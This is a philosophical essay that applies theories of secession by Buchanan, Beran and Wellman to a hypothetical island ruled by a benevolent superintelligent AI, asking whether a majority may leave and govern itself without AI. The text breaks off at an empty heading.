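# The Right to Secede by Majority Vote and the Human Capacity to Govern Without Advanced AI

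## The right to secede and the case of leaving an AI-run order

Secession is the withdrawal of a group of people, with the territory they live on, from a political order to form their own. Norway left its union with Sweden this way in 1905, and the Baltic republics left the Soviet Union in 1991. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether a group has a moral right to secede when its government has treated it justly. Some think a majority vote can be enough even then, provided that both the new state and the old one can still protect people's rights. Others think only serious injustice can justify breaking up a state without its consent.

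Suppose an AI far more able than any human ran a country's public affairs well. Would part of the population have the right to leave by majority vote, and could it then govern itself? The main theorists of secession wrote about ordinary states, so applying their arguments to rule by an AI goes beyond what they claimed.

### Leaving with the land

Weltman (2018) defines secession slightly more broadly, to also include groups that leave to join another existing state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* calls this variant "irredentist" secession and keeps the classic sense for groups that try to found a new state. Only the classic sense matters for people who want to govern themselves. States can also break up without secession, as when Czechoslovakia's leaders agreed to divide the country in two and when Malaysia expelled Singapore.

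In his 1991 book *Secession*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan compared the secessionist with two other people who reject a government's authority, the revolutionary and the emigrant. As Tomasi explains in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, a review of the book, the revolutionary wants to overthrow the government or remake the whole system, while the emigrant leaves the government as it is and moves out of its jurisdiction. The secessionist also leaves the government in place but wants to move its border, and so needs a claim to the land.

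International law gives people a much broader right to emigrate than to secede. Sam (2023), in *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation*, points out that under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights everyone may leave any country, including their own. International practice permits secession without the state's agreement only where a foreign power had unjustly colonized the territory. The usual explanation for this difference is that secessionists take land with them. Lea Brilmayer, a scholar of international law, argued that because they take a tangible asset, they must offer a justification that emigrants do not need.

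Sam doubts that land matters so much. Emigrants take skills, capital and future tax payments with them, and for many countries that loss is now far larger than anything a secessionist movement threatens. Sam uses this comparison to argue for taxing some emigrants, but someone who is surer of the right to emigrate than of the case against secession could use it to argue for freer secession.

Emigration is also a poor substitute for secession in the AI case. Moving helps a person who objects to AI rule only if another country is not governed by AI. If every country had handed its government to AI systems, secession would be the only way to escape their rule without overthrowing them.

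### What kind of right

Secession is consensual if the state agrees to it or the constitution provides a procedure for it, and unilateral otherwise. Norway's exit from its union with Sweden is a standard example of consensual secession, although Sweden consented late. The Norwegian parliament declared the union over on its own authority on 7 June 1905, and voters backed the declaration in August by 368,208 to 184. Sweden recognised the new state only after months of tension and then negotiation.

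In 1998, Canada's Supreme Court described a constitutional route to secession. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Reference re Secession of Quebec*, the court ruled that Quebec could not lawfully leave on its own, but that the rest of Canada would have to negotiate if a clear majority voted to leave on a clear question. Croatia, by contrast, left Yugoslavia unilaterally, and mass violence followed. Nearly all the moral argument is about unilateral secession, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as more common, more controversial and more likely to end in bloodshed than consensual secession.

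"A right to secede" can mean either a permission or a claim-right. A driver who spots an empty space on a public street has only a permission to park there, so another driver who gets to it first does her no wrong. She has a claim-right to her own driveway because other people have a duty to keep off it.

Writers on secession rarely make clear whether the right they mean is a permission or a claim-right. A permission to secede leaves the state free to try to stop the group, while a claim-right gives the state a duty not to interfere. Under AI rule, it is less obvious who would owe that duty, but the people who carry out the AI's decisions can owe it even if a machine cannot owe anything to anyone.

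The right to secede in dispute is pro tanto, which means that it holds unless weightier considerations defeat it. A tenant, for example, has a right to keep strangers out of her flat, but firefighters may break down the door when the kitchen is burning. A claim-right to secede whatever the consequences would be implausible, since secession can start wars. A pro tanto right settles less than its defenders might like, because whether a group may secede then depends on which considerations are weighty enough to defeat the right. But it does shift the burden of argument to anyone who wants to block the secession, who has to show that such considerations exist.

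### Three families of theory

What gives a group such a right in the first place? Most answers belong to one of three families.

- Remedial right only theories: a group can gain a right to secede unilaterally only by suffering serious and persistent injustice, such as mass killing or the unjust annexation of its land. Buchanan's is the most prominent.
- Nationalist theories: a nation or distinct people has the right because of what it is, with or without injustice. Philosophers also call these theories "ascriptivist", because the trait that marks out the group (nationality, but in some versions religion or ethnicity) is one that people do not choose.
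- Plebiscitary theories: a majority in any territory has the right, whatever its culture or nationality, if it is able to govern. Christopher Heath Wellman, the best-known defender, adds that the remaining polity, meaning what is left of the original state, must be able to govern too. This double requirement is the dual viability condition.

Nationalist and plebiscitary theories are both primary right theories, because neither makes the right to secede depend on an earlier wrong. "Choice theory" can mean any primary right theory, but Speetzen and Wellman (2016) note in *Choice Theories of Secession* that writers often treat nationalist theories separately and reserve "choice" for views that do not require a common culture, language or history.

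A few positions fit none of the three. Margaret Moore holds that a population, whether or not it is a nation, has a claim to self-government if it shares a political identity, has a history of cooperating, occupies its land justly, and is willing and able to govern it. Weltman would allow a right to secede only where secession is better from a cosmopolitan point of view, which gives no special standing to members of any one state.

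Another possible ground for secession is being in a permanent minority, whose basic convictions conflict with how the state is set up, so they cannot hope to win the next vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is religious believers who want a theocracy but live under a firm separation of church and state. People who believe that only humans should govern humans would be in much the same position under an AI government. Nobody has yet developed this ground into a theory as detailed as the other three, and even its sympathisers admit that it might support only self-government within the state.

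### Government by a superintelligent system

*AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as any kind of mind that far outperforms people at almost every sort of thinking that matters. Superintelligent governance would be an order in which such an AI makes or steers the main public decisions. This would include an order in which a human parliament passed whatever the AI drafted because no member could judge the drafts. No country has such a government, and *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a study of legal personality, treats superintelligence itself as still hypothetical.

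*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a cautious version of AI governance. The AI system has authority over one specified field, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must reauthorize it at regular intervals. Even when the system honestly tries to do its job, Rost finds structural failures on four of six tests of good government.

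Rost argues that the ordinary checks on power depend on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds. Legislators can supervise a central bank because they can see whether inflation is on target and can follow the bankers' testimony. They could not supervise an AI system this way if no human could follow its reasoning. The argument is conceptual, not based on experience of such a government, but if it works against a system with a narrow mandate, it should work at least as well against one that runs everything.

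Whether people should hand decisions to such systems became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping people in charge. Castro (2026) reported, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Amodei also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task. Axios stood by its story.

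### The island

A hypothetical island has 400,000 residents, 300,000 of whom can vote. A superintelligent system governs it, making the law and running the courts, health care and defence, and has wronged no one. The system also governs other territories, which would stay under it if the island left. Without those territories, no polity would remain, and the islanders' departure would be a revolution in Buchanan's sense rather than a secession. The order has no constitutional procedure for leaving, so seceding without its consent would be unilateral.

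The stipulation that the system has wronged no one means that it has committed none of the injustices that remedial theorists list: it has not violated anyone's basic rights, seized the island, or broken an agreement on self-government. Some philosophers would reply that AI rule is a wrong in itself. Philip Pettit, on whom Rost draws, defines freedom as the absence of anyone's capacity to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life, whether or not they use it. By that standard, even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions. The island case assumes that Pettit's standard does not make good AI government an injustice. If it did, the islanders might have a remedial claim, and the question of whether a group can leave a government that has treated it well would not arise.

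The islanders would also have to decide how much AI to give up, and "without advanced AI" could mean three very different futures. In one, they would end AI rule but keep AI tools of their own. People would make the public decisions, and systems under the islanders' control, including general-purpose ones, would draft, calculate and advise. This follows Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task, which is difficult to maintain.

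Rost cites a modest precedent from 2016, when the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend, but did not let the program decide the sentence. Rost thinks this arrangement can last because the gap in ability between the program and the judges is small, and judges can still judge for themselves. Island officials who could not assess the advice they received would, in effect, have restored superintelligent governance.

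A stricter island would allow only narrow tools, which do one kind of work and are useless outside it, such as a program that reads X-rays or forecasts storms. Narrow tools can still be powerful. *AI as IA* cites Bostrom's "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field but cannot be applied beyond it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which society lets narrow systems act on the public freely but forbids general ones to affect anyone without that person's consent. The line between the two in that scenario is always a judgement call, and the island would need people competent to make such judgements.

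The islanders could also do without AI altogether. Every government did so before the middle of the twentieth century, which is good evidence that people can live that way. It is weaker evidence that the islanders could, because after years in which an AI system ran the courts and hospitals, the island might have few people who have ever tried a case or managed a ward.

Whether the islanders have their own AI tools or none affects their political capacity, meaning their ability to maintain institutions that protect their own members' human rights and respect those of outsiders. Having the tools would probably make it easier to keep the hospitals open but harder to show that the islanders, and not the tools, were governing.

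Under a remedial right only theory, the islanders have no unilateral right to leave, however many of them want to. A nationalist would first ask whether they are a people, and sharing an island and a dislike of AI rule may not make them one. Only a plebiscitary theory makes their right depend on how they vote and on whether they and those who stay behind could each govern decently afterwards.

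## Beran's view that political membership must be voluntary

The philosopher Harry Beran defended a plebiscitary theory of secession in 1984, when few philosophers had written about the subject, and published a revised version in 1998. In his view, a state is an association of adults, and nobody may keep them in it against their will. Freeman (1999), in *Self-determination in international politics*, calls the theory voluntarist and notes that it makes human-rights violations neither necessary nor sufficient for a right to secede.

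### From one person to a territory

The argument has five steps.

1. Adults have a right to run their own lives, which includes a right to associate with anyone who is willing to associate with them.
2. A state is an association, so it has authority over people only if they consent.
3. A state governs a territory, so people cannot leave it one at a time and go on living where they live. Those who share a stretch of land have to leave together.
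4. They will seldom all agree. A majority vote settles the matter in the way that leaves the most people in a state they want, among fellow citizens who want them.
5. So if most people in a territory want to secede, the state should let them, provided that secession is morally and practically possible.

Beran took the first step to be the core of liberalism, the tradition that puts individual freedom and rights first. The second step follows if political membership works like other memberships. Webb (2006) explains in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* that, on this view, a state has no enforceable moral claim on people beyond what they have freely accepted. People must also consent for themselves. Pavlović (2022), in *Examining Normative and Applicable Aspects of the Plebiscitary Theory of Secession*, reads Beran as holding that nobody must stay in a state just because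 their ancestors joined it. But people can consent passively, by not questioning the state's constitution or borders.

Webb objects that people have many duties they never agreed to. Parents cannot end their duties to a child by withdrawing consent, and a doctor owes care to a patient because the patient is vulnerable. Citizens may owe something to their state in the same way. These examples show that consent is not the only source of duty. But a parent who cannot cope may hand the child to someone who can, and the duty to see that people have courts and hospitals similarly does not settle which state should run them.

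The third step is weaker. The right starts with individuals, but only a group on a piece of land can use it, so Beran has to explain what entitles the group to the land. He wrote in 1998 that people may form territorial communities on land "they rightfully hold or acquire". Freeman finds several theories of rightful holding in Beran's work: people may live in their traditional homeland, a community may keep land that it acquired justly and needs in order to exist, and everyone is entitled to a fair share of the habitable earth. These theories can conflict, since a small people with a huge traditional homeland holds more than a fair share. Owning land also doesn't normally settle whose law applies on it. For example, a foreigner who buys a farm in Kansas cannot choose which courts have authority over it. Freeman's criticism that this link in the argument is logically confused seems right.

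### Voting again inside the new border

Most majority votes leave a large outvoted minority, which is a problem for a theory that begins with individual consent. Beran's remedy is the reiterated majority vote. In Beran's example, a separatist movement in Wysteria names the area where it wants a vote, North Wysteria. If a majority there votes to leave Wysteria, any area within North Wysteria may then vote on leaving North Wysteria, and may rejoin Wysteria if it likes.

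Suppose 100,000 people vote in North Wysteria and 60,000 of them choose secession, which leaves the other 40,000 in a state they did not want. But 20,000 of the voters live in a single valley, and 15,000 of those voted to stay in Wysteria. If the valley votes again and rejoins Wysteria, 15,000 more people live in the state they chose and 5,000 fewer do. That raises the total across the whole area from 60,000 to 70,000.

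This result holds for any numbers, as long as people care only about which state they end up in. When a district follows its own majority, the larger of its two camps gets the state it wants, so the number of satisfied people can rise but never fall. This is why Beran held that a smaller community's wish about borders always overrides that of the larger community around it.

Another of his reasons concerns what makes majority rule legitimate. Ten friends who have agreed to eat together can fairly vote on the restaurant, but they cannot vote to make an eleventh person come along. Similarly, a majority of all Wysterians has no authority to keep North Wysteria in, because northerners dispute whether they belong to the group that votes.

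Some northerners who voted to secede may have assumed that North Wysteria would include the valley and its reservoir, and might have voted differently if they had known they would lose both. They could ask for a new vote on the smaller territory, but Beran's procedure gives them no way to keep the valley.

### When the state may refuse

The right is only pro tanto. In 1984 Beran listed six conditions that could justify a state in refusing to let a group go:

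- the group is too small to take on the basic responsibilities of an independent state;
- it will not let subgroups secede from it in turn, although they could;
- it wants to exploit or oppress a subgroup that cannot secede, for instance because its members live scattered among everyone else;
- its territory does not lie on the state's border, so that secession would create an enclave;
- its territory is essential to the existing state for cultural, economic or military reasons;
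- its territory holds a disproportionate share of the existing state's economic resources.

The second condition requires consistency, which real movements often find awkward. When Quebec was considering independence in the 1990s, Stephen Harper, later Canada's prime minister, drafted a bill that would have allowed a referendum to include an extra question, asking voters whether their community should leave Quebec and remain in Canada if Quebec left. The bill never became law.

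*Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*, by Graíño Ferrer and Kühn, describes how opponents of Catalan independence invented a region called Tabarnia, covering Barcelona, its surroundings and Tarragona, where only a minority want to leave Spain. They then claimed for it the same "right to decide" that separatists claimed for Catalonia, and many people could not tell whether they were joking. The separatists had accepted such a right for the Val d'Aran, a small Pyrenean valley with its own culture, but letting Barcelona go would have meant losing their capital. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn clearly prefer Catalonia inside Spain, but it is fair to test any movement that argues from free association, as they do, by asking whether it would accept the same vote in a district it could not do without.

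Beran later came to accept enclaves, whether tiny independent countries inside a state or pockets of land belonging to a neighbour. In 1998 he considered how Yugoslavia might have broken up if its communities had voted one by one. He thought many Serbian communities in Bosnia and Croatia would have joined Serbia, and some Croatian ones in Serbia and Bosnia would probably have joined Croatia. Accepting enclaves was sensible, because a rule against them would forbid many of the second votes on which his theory relies. But it also makes governing harder, because roads and water pipes would cross many more borders.

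The last two conditions protect the people who stay behind and have little to do with consent. Under them, a group can lose its right to secede merely because it lives on top of an oil field. Angell and Huseby note in *Secession and Political Capacity* that Beran demands more fairness than only requiring both polities to be able to govern, and they agree with him. But a state could often protect itself by accepting compensation or a share of the oil revenue instead of refusing secession. That fits better with Beran's own belief that the two sides can in principle settle property disputes by agreement.

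### Marriage and moral autonomy

The philosopher David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion in 1994 by comparing political association with marriage. A man may marry a woman if they choose each other, but he has no right to marry one who rejects him. In *A Theory of Secession*, Wellman quotes this comparison and extends it to argue against theories that allow secession only after injustice. He argues that if parents chose their children's spouses, and the children could divorce only if their spouses mistreated them, nobody would say the children were free to choose whom to live with.

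Pavlović replies that courts handle divorces under settled law, while almost no settled law governs secession, so the outcome depends largely on what powerful states want. That is true of present law, but countries could agree on better rules. A bigger difference is that one spouse can leave without taking anyone else along, whereas if 60 per cent of a region votes to secede, they take the other 40 per cent out of the state against their will.

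Gauthier replies that the right to choose one's political associates is a "weak right", which people must exercise in coordination so that as many as possible end up in associations that they and their fellow members want. This is close to Beran's case for majority voting. The political philosopher Alan Patten doubts that a majority vote achieves that goal when many people feel attached to both the region and the larger state. In a region with its own national identity, a vote to secede gives one camp exactly what it wants and the rest nothing, while a shared state that recognises both identities gives everybody something. Patten's objection is strongest when the vote is close. If nine people in ten want to leave, it is hard to argue that keeping them in for the sake of the tenth respects everyone's wishes.

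In 1995, the political scientist Daniel Philpott based an argument for secession on moral autonomy, Immanuel Kant's idea that people are capable of governing themselves by their own reason. Philpott sees this autonomy as the basis of both liberalism and democracy. He argues that people who can direct their own lives should have a share in making the laws they live under, and that a group that governs itself gives its members a larger share. He adds that the new state must protect the rights its citizens already had.

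Freeman considers Philpott's theory not very different from Beran's, and the two would give the same result in most real cases. But Beran asks whether people accept the association they live in, while Philpott asks whether they take part in running it. A country whose citizens had happily handed all decisions to a king would pass Beran's test and fail Philpott's.

Buchanan, the remedial theorist, objects to deriving a majority's right from individual self-determination, and Pavlović takes up the objection. Under majority rule, someone who loses the vote has to live by other people's decision, and even the winners did not decide alone. So a majority's choice to secede cannot simply be the sum of each member's autonomy. Defenders can reply that every democratic decision has losers, and that nobody thinks this makes taxes or speed limits illegitimate. This reply works for Philpott, who requires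 only that people have a fair share in decisions. It helps Beran less, because his second step requires consent, and people do not consent to a result just by losing the vote.

### Who decides who votes

In 1956 the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings mocked the idea of letting the people settle borders, saying that the people cannot decide until someone decides who the people are. North Wysteria may leave if only northerners vote but may have to stay if all Wysterians do, so whoever chooses the voters has a large influence on the result.

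Beran thought that the reiterated vote answered Jennings's objection, because it always produces a definite result. In his view, a movement may draw its first boundary anywhere, since any area wrongly included can vote itself out. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn object that somebody has to mark out an area, however small, before anyone in it can vote, and no majority can have approved that first boundary, so repeating the vote only moves the problem to a smaller area.

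They are right, although later votes reduce the problem. A bad first boundary does lasting harm only to dissenters whom those votes cannot reach. Dissenters who live together in one valley can still leave, but no boundary will help those who live in every third house on every street. A definite result also need not be the only possible one. If 550 of a town's 1,000 voters want to leave, dividing the town into districts from north to south may well produce a different final map than dividing it from east to west, even though a majority vote decided every stage of both. Beran does not explain which map has the better claim.

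Graíño Ferrer and Kühn also doubt that neighbours form a natural political association. People mostly live where they have work and family, and they associate with their neighbours because they already live next to them. If districts decided which state they belonged to, moving house would become a political act, and newcomers might tip the next vote. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn also expect the resulting states to be less tolerant of difference, since people who had sorted themselves by political preference would have less practice living with those who disagreed. There isn't much evidence for this prediction, but it is plausible.

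### How far the splitting goes

The reasoning in the North Wysteria example also applies to districts smaller than valleys. If smaller districts satisfy more people, then districts of one person would satisfy everyone, and no state would be left. Wellman raises this objection to any theory that rests on free association alone. A state has to cover a continuous territory to keep the peace, and it could not do so if it had authority only over residents who had agreed to it. He concludes that unlimited free association would lead to anarchy.

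Wellman acknowledges that Beran and Gauthier are not anarchists, but he rejects two arguments that believers in free association use to avoid anarchism. Some argue that citizens have already consented, for instance by voting. But elections never offer voters the option of having no government over them. Wellman compares them to a kidnapping victim who is asked whether she would rather die by gun or by knife, and who does not consent to her death by answering. Others argue that nearly everyone would consent if asked. Perhaps they would, but a theory that takes consent seriously would still have to release the few who refused.

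Beran's first condition shows how strong the objection is. If all 200 people in a village want to leave, the existing state may keep them because they are too few to run a state, even though they have all refused its authority. Either authority does not need consent, or the state has no authority over the village. Beran could retreat to the more modest aim of a society that comes "as close as a society can to being a voluntary scheme". That would avoid anarchy, but consent would then have to be weighed against the need for working government, and Beran would have to say how much government people need before their wishes can prevail.

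Short of anarchy, there is the fear that one secession leads to another until the world has thousands of quarrelling little states. Freeman reports four answers that Beran gave in 1984:

- Secession is almost never justified if it leads to war, although the blame falls on the state if it starts a war to stop an otherwise justified secession.
- War apart, the case for freedom outweighs the drawbacks of having more states.
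- Groups will usually see that it is in their own interest not to split too far.
- States can keep many groups by making sensible concessions.

The third answer is the most important because, if it is right, people with a right to leave would seldom use it. A new state needs an army, a currency and embassies, and small groups have good reason to avoid the expense. Freeman thinks neither Beran nor his critics can rely on simple generalisations about war. He cites the historian Alfred Cobban, who found no historical support for the fear that small states fight each other more than great powers do.

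Beran's first answer concedes more than it may seem to, because if the risk of war can defeat a claim to secede, a state can weaken that claim by threatening war. Blaming the state for the war does little to help the secessionists if they still ought to stay.

Critics pressed Beran to narrow the right to secede. In 1984 Anthony Birch, a political scientist, published a rival liberal theory that allows a group to secede only if it has a serious grievance. Beran replied in 1988 but did not adopt the restriction. In his 1998 paper, he still gave the right to any self-defined territorial group that can meet the conditions, even if no one has wronged it.

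### Consent on the island

Beran did not write about AI, but his argument applies fairly directly to the island governed by a superintelligent system. Under Beran's second step, the system's good record gives the islanders excellent reasons to consent, but it cannot replace their consent. Similarly, a stranger who took over someone's savings without asking and doubled them would still have to return them on request.

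Webb asks why it should matter who governs people if they are governed equally well. The question is harder to answer on the island than in most countries, because leaving might make government worse. Beran would reply that the islanders are entitled to leave even if it turns out badly, just as they may leave a good employer for a risky job.

On Pavlović's reading of Beran, a vote by the islanders' parents to adopt the system would not bind the current generation. The system's defenders might also say that the islanders have consented by not complaining. Silence can count as consent when people have a tolerable way of refusing, but if every other country also had an AI government, staying at home would show very little about whether an islander consented.

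The islanders easily meet most of the six conditions. Their population is about the same size as Iceland's. The sea is an obvious border, so Jennings's question about where to draw the first line is easier to answer here than almost anywhere, and their secession would not create an enclave. The fifth condition could matter more. If the system kept its main data centres on the island and needed them to govern its other territories, the people who depended on the system in those territories would have a serious objection. The islanders might meet this objection by leaving the data centres under the system's control until it could build replacements.

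The second condition would bind them as well. If the island votes to leave but a town of 30,000 on the north coast prefers the system's rule, the town may go back under the reiterated vote. The island would then have a human government on one side of a road and an AI government on the other. A movement that wanted to free the whole island from AI would hate this result, but it could not refuse the town a vote without giving up the argument that justified its own. Supporters of the system scattered across the island could not secede, so they would have to accept human government or move to one of the system's other territories.

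Philpott's argument would apply even if the islanders had once freely agreed to the system. In that case, Beran could not object to its rule while most of them remained content. Philpott could still say that they no longer had a real share in making their own laws and that this was a reason to want self-government, though they would have no claim to leave until most of them wanted it.

Webb's examples of the parent and the doctor count against a careless departure. Some islanders depend on the hospitals every day and could die if nobody else could run them. Those who vote to leave would owe these patients working hospitals, whether or not they had agreed to provide them. Beran's theory covers this only by requiring the group to be large enough for the basic responsibilities of a state, and 400,000 people could meet that requirement without a trained surgeon among them.

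## Wellman's view that any group able to govern may leave

Whereas Beran started from consent and then had to make room for government, Christopher Heath Wellman starts from the need for government and asks how much choice it leaves people. Wellman (1995) first presented his theory in *A Defense of Secession and Political Self-Determination* and developed it ten years later in *A Theory of Secession*.

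1. Life without a state would be dangerous for almost everyone. Only states can remove the danger, and they can do it at a reasonable cost to the people they coerce.
2. People have a duty to help rescue others from serious danger when the cost to themselves is reasonable. A state may therefore coerce them without their consent.
3. This permission covers only what the rescue requires.
4. Beyond that, people should be free to run their own lives, and groups their own affairs.
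5. If a group can do a state's essential work in its own territory, and the remaining polity can still do that work elsewhere, nobody's rescue depends on keeping the group in.
6. The group may therefore leave if a majority wants to.

Wellman does not fully defend the fourth step. He assumes that self-determination is valuable and admits that the argument will not persuade anyone who disagrees.

### Why a state may coerce people who never agreed

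In *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, Wellman describes what would go wrong if a state disappeared. Even well-meaning people would quarrel, because nobody could settle the details of who owns what. More people would steal once nobody caught thieves, and victims would spend their energy guarding what they had instead of producing more. Victims would also have to punish offenders themselves, and some would punish the wrong person or punish too harshly, leading the punished person's friends and family to retaliate. States prevent these problems by making laws, enforcing them and running courts.

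Wellman, like Beran, thinks these benefits do not justify coercion by themselves. In his view, a state may coerce people because others would be in danger if it did not. He illustrates this with a story, which the philosopher Christopher Morris retells in a review of Wellman's book. Antonio picks up a hitchhiker, Bathsheba, and agrees to take her to the next town, Pleasantville, but no farther. When they arrive, gangs are destroying the town, and she begs him to drive her out. Wellman thinks Antonio must do so. Antonio never agreed to take her farther and has no special tie to her, but she is in great danger and he can help her with little trouble.

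Citizens are in Antonio's position. They have to put up with laws and taxes because, without these, other people would be unsafe. Wellman concedes that one person's refusal would hardly endanger anyone, but a state that excused everyone who refused could not protect people for long.

Morris doubts that this reasoning justifies much of what states do, such as subsidizing universities or providing public health care. He seems right about universities, but health care is harder to exclude, since someone with a burst appendix is in as much danger as Bathsheba was.

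The justification also lapses when the rescue can be done another way. If a bus had been about to leave Pleasantville with a free seat, Antonio could have driven off alone. A state's claim to territory works the same way in Wellman's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he starts by asking what entitles the existing state to the land, rather than what entitles secessionists to it. The only convincing answer he finds is that the state needs the land to perform its functions. In a 2025 book he compares the state to a parent, who has authority over a five-year-old but not over an adult child, even if the parent is still willing and able to take charge.

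### The three conditions

Wellman gives a group the right to secede unilaterally if:

- a majority in the territory votes for it;
- the group is willing and able to run a state that performs the essential functions;
- the remaining polity can still perform them too.

The last two make up the dual viability condition, which lets Wellman avoid the trouble Beran had with small groups. Two hundred villagers who reject the state may not leave it if they cannot run their own courts and police. Their lack of consent does not undermine the state's authority, because that authority never rested on consent. The condition also limits how far states can splinter, since Wellman expects groups to become less able to govern as they get smaller and poorer.

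For Wellman, a seceding group must be willing as well as able to protect the rights of everyone it would govern. He rejects ten objections that Abraham Lincoln raised against the Confederacy's secession, yet still concludes that the Union was justified in resisting. Webb takes this as a sign that, for Wellman, a group loses its right to secede if it would mistreat a minority. The Confederacy intended to keep millions of people enslaved, so it was plainly not going to protect the rights of everyone it ruled.

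Webb thinks that such limits put Wellman in a dilemma. If only groups that respect individual autonomy and equality may leave, those values are the real basis of the theory, and few secessionist movements will qualify. If self-determination is the basis, it is unclear why an illiberal group should have to stay. But a value can matter for its own sake and still have limits. Nobody may become a contract killer, but that does not mean the freedom to choose a job matters only when people choose well. Webb argues more convincingly that the right will apply to fewer groups than the theory's permissive reputation suggests.

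Wellman defends the right to secede without recommending secession. He compares himself to someone who supports no-fault divorce but believes too many couples separate, and he would rather see states join larger unions. Similarly, an islander could vote to stay under the superintelligent system and still think the majority was entitled to leave.

### If better government gave a title to rule

Even if a state no longer needs a territory in order to protect people, it doesn't follow that its residents should decide who governs them. Perhaps whoever would govern them best should do it. Wellman rejects this idea by considering annexation and colonization.

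If being better at governing gave a country the right to rule others, Denmark could take over Portugal without wronging anyone, as long as it shed no blood and ran Portugal's courts and hospitals better than the Portuguese do. Almost everyone would think such a takeover wrong. Wellman holds that colonizing people is wrong even if it improves their lives. He makes a similar point about democracy, which most people regard as a right even if an undemocratic system would get better results. He thinks the best explanation of these judgements is that a group able to govern itself has a claim to do so, even if someone else would do it better.

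Wellman was writing about human governments, but his argument applies with little change to a superior AI ruler. If governing better gave a right to rule, an AI that outperformed every government would be entitled to take over Denmark and Portugal. Anyone who thinks the Danes would be entitled to refuse must therefore reject the idea that governing better is enough to justify rule.

The island differs from Denmark because the system already governs it and would be keeping territory, not taking it. But this difference does little to justify the system's keeping the island. Colonial powers were also already in charge when their subjects demanded independence, and few people now think that competent administration entitled them to stay.

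Some writers on AI reach a similar conclusion without discussing annexation. Rost argues that even demonstrably better policies would not settle whether an AI had the right to govern, and that citizens might be unable to tell whether it was treating them as equals even if it was. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), authority is legitimate only if people who are roughly equals grant it conditionally. Hardly anyone would feel qualified to resist a judgement they believed to be superintelligent, so in practice the grant would become unconditional.

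Not everyone will share Wellman's judgements. Morris would not always choose democracy over a less democratic system that promised better results, and he points out that Americans already live with the Federal Reserve and the higher courts, which are not obviously democratic. Congress created the Federal Reserve, though, and can rewrite its mandate. Weltman (2024) observes that cosmopolitanism seems to permit interfering in other countries by force for as long as protecting human rights requires it, which on some definitions would be colonialism. Someone who cares only about results could go further and accept the Danish takeover.

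Webb makes a more basic objection, that the argument is circular. Wellman uses the wrongness of colonization and annexation to show that self-determination matters. But the natural explanation of why they are wrong is that they violate self-determination, which assumes that self-determination matters. If he replies that we simply intuit that they are wrong, then the importance of self-determination will change whenever our intuitions do.

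The charge of circularity is too strong. People often support a general principle by showing that it explains judgements they were already confident about, and they can be confident that taking over Portugal would be wrong before they have a theory of why. Webb's point about changing intuitions is more worrying, especially for the island. Our judgements about colonialism come from a history in which colonizers exploited the people they claimed to be helping. Perhaps people object to the exploitation and would mind benevolent foreign rule much less if they saw it. Islanders who had grown up under a superintelligent system might find its rule as natural as Europeans once found monarchy. Wellman could then no longer appeal to their intuitions, although he could still say they were mistaken.

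### Why the right belongs to the group

Wellman restated the theory with the philosopher Andrew Altman in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009). They call a state legitimate if it adequately protects its own members' human rights and respects everyone else's. They hold that a legitimate state has a right to self-determination, and that this right is collective and does not reduce to the rights of its individual members.

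The Portuguese example suggests why. A single voter who came under Danish rule would lose one vote among millions, which almost never decides an election. She would have about as much control over her own life as before, and possibly more if the hospitals improved. If the takeover is still seriously wrong, it seems to wrong the Portuguese as a group. This version of the theory also avoids Buchanan's objection that a majority's choice cannot be the sum of each member's autonomy, because Altman and Wellman never treat that choice as a sum.

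But Altman and Wellman also believe that only individuals matter morally in the end. In *A Nationalist Theory of Secession*, Maguire (2022) reconstructs how they fit the two beliefs together. The members of a legitimate state have achieved something together, and other people owe them respect for it, much as a student owes the economist Amartya Sen respect for his work. The inhabitants of a colony have not had the chance to achieve this, but others owe them respect for what they are capable of. Altman and Wellman say imperial rule insults colonized people by expressing the attitude "You cannot govern yourselves properly, and so we must govern you." They compare it to a law against women driving, which would insult every woman able to drive safely.

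Maguire asks who shares in the achievement. If people earn respect by voting, paying taxes and obeying the law, an American annexation of Canada would wrong Canada's active, long-established citizens but not its children or recent immigrants. That would be odd, but Maguire does not think our intuitions about such cases are clear enough to refute the theory.

The philosopher Steven Weimer raises a stronger objection. Scots already help to govern a democratic state, so a British government that refused to let Scotland leave would not be denying that Scots are able to govern. Maguire agrees, and thinks that respect for past achievements does not give most regions of a legitimate state a right to leave either. This is a serious problem for Altman and Wellman, because they wanted a right that groups like the Scots could use.

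The problem is much smaller for the islanders, who are closer to a colony than to Scotland. They can't point to any achievement in self-government, but they also have no real share in governing, so nobody can tell them that they already exercise their abilities as citizens of a larger democracy. Wellman believes in a right to democracy, so he can't easily say that the system has wronged no one, unless the islanders or their parents freely chose it.

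The comparison with driving helps them less. A ban on women drivers is insulting because it treats competent people as incompetent. But suppose self-driving cars became so safe that a government banned all human driving. Good drivers might resent the ban, but it would not insult them, since it would apply to everyone and would not imply that they drove badly by human standards. The system's defenders could similarly grant that the islanders would govern themselves adequately, and claim only that the system governs them better.

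The islanders' best reply is that drivers mostly endanger other people, while a self-governing group mostly suffers from its own mistakes. This is a good reply for those who vote to leave, but a weaker one for the neighbours they outvote, who will suffer the same consequences without having chosen them.

### The land

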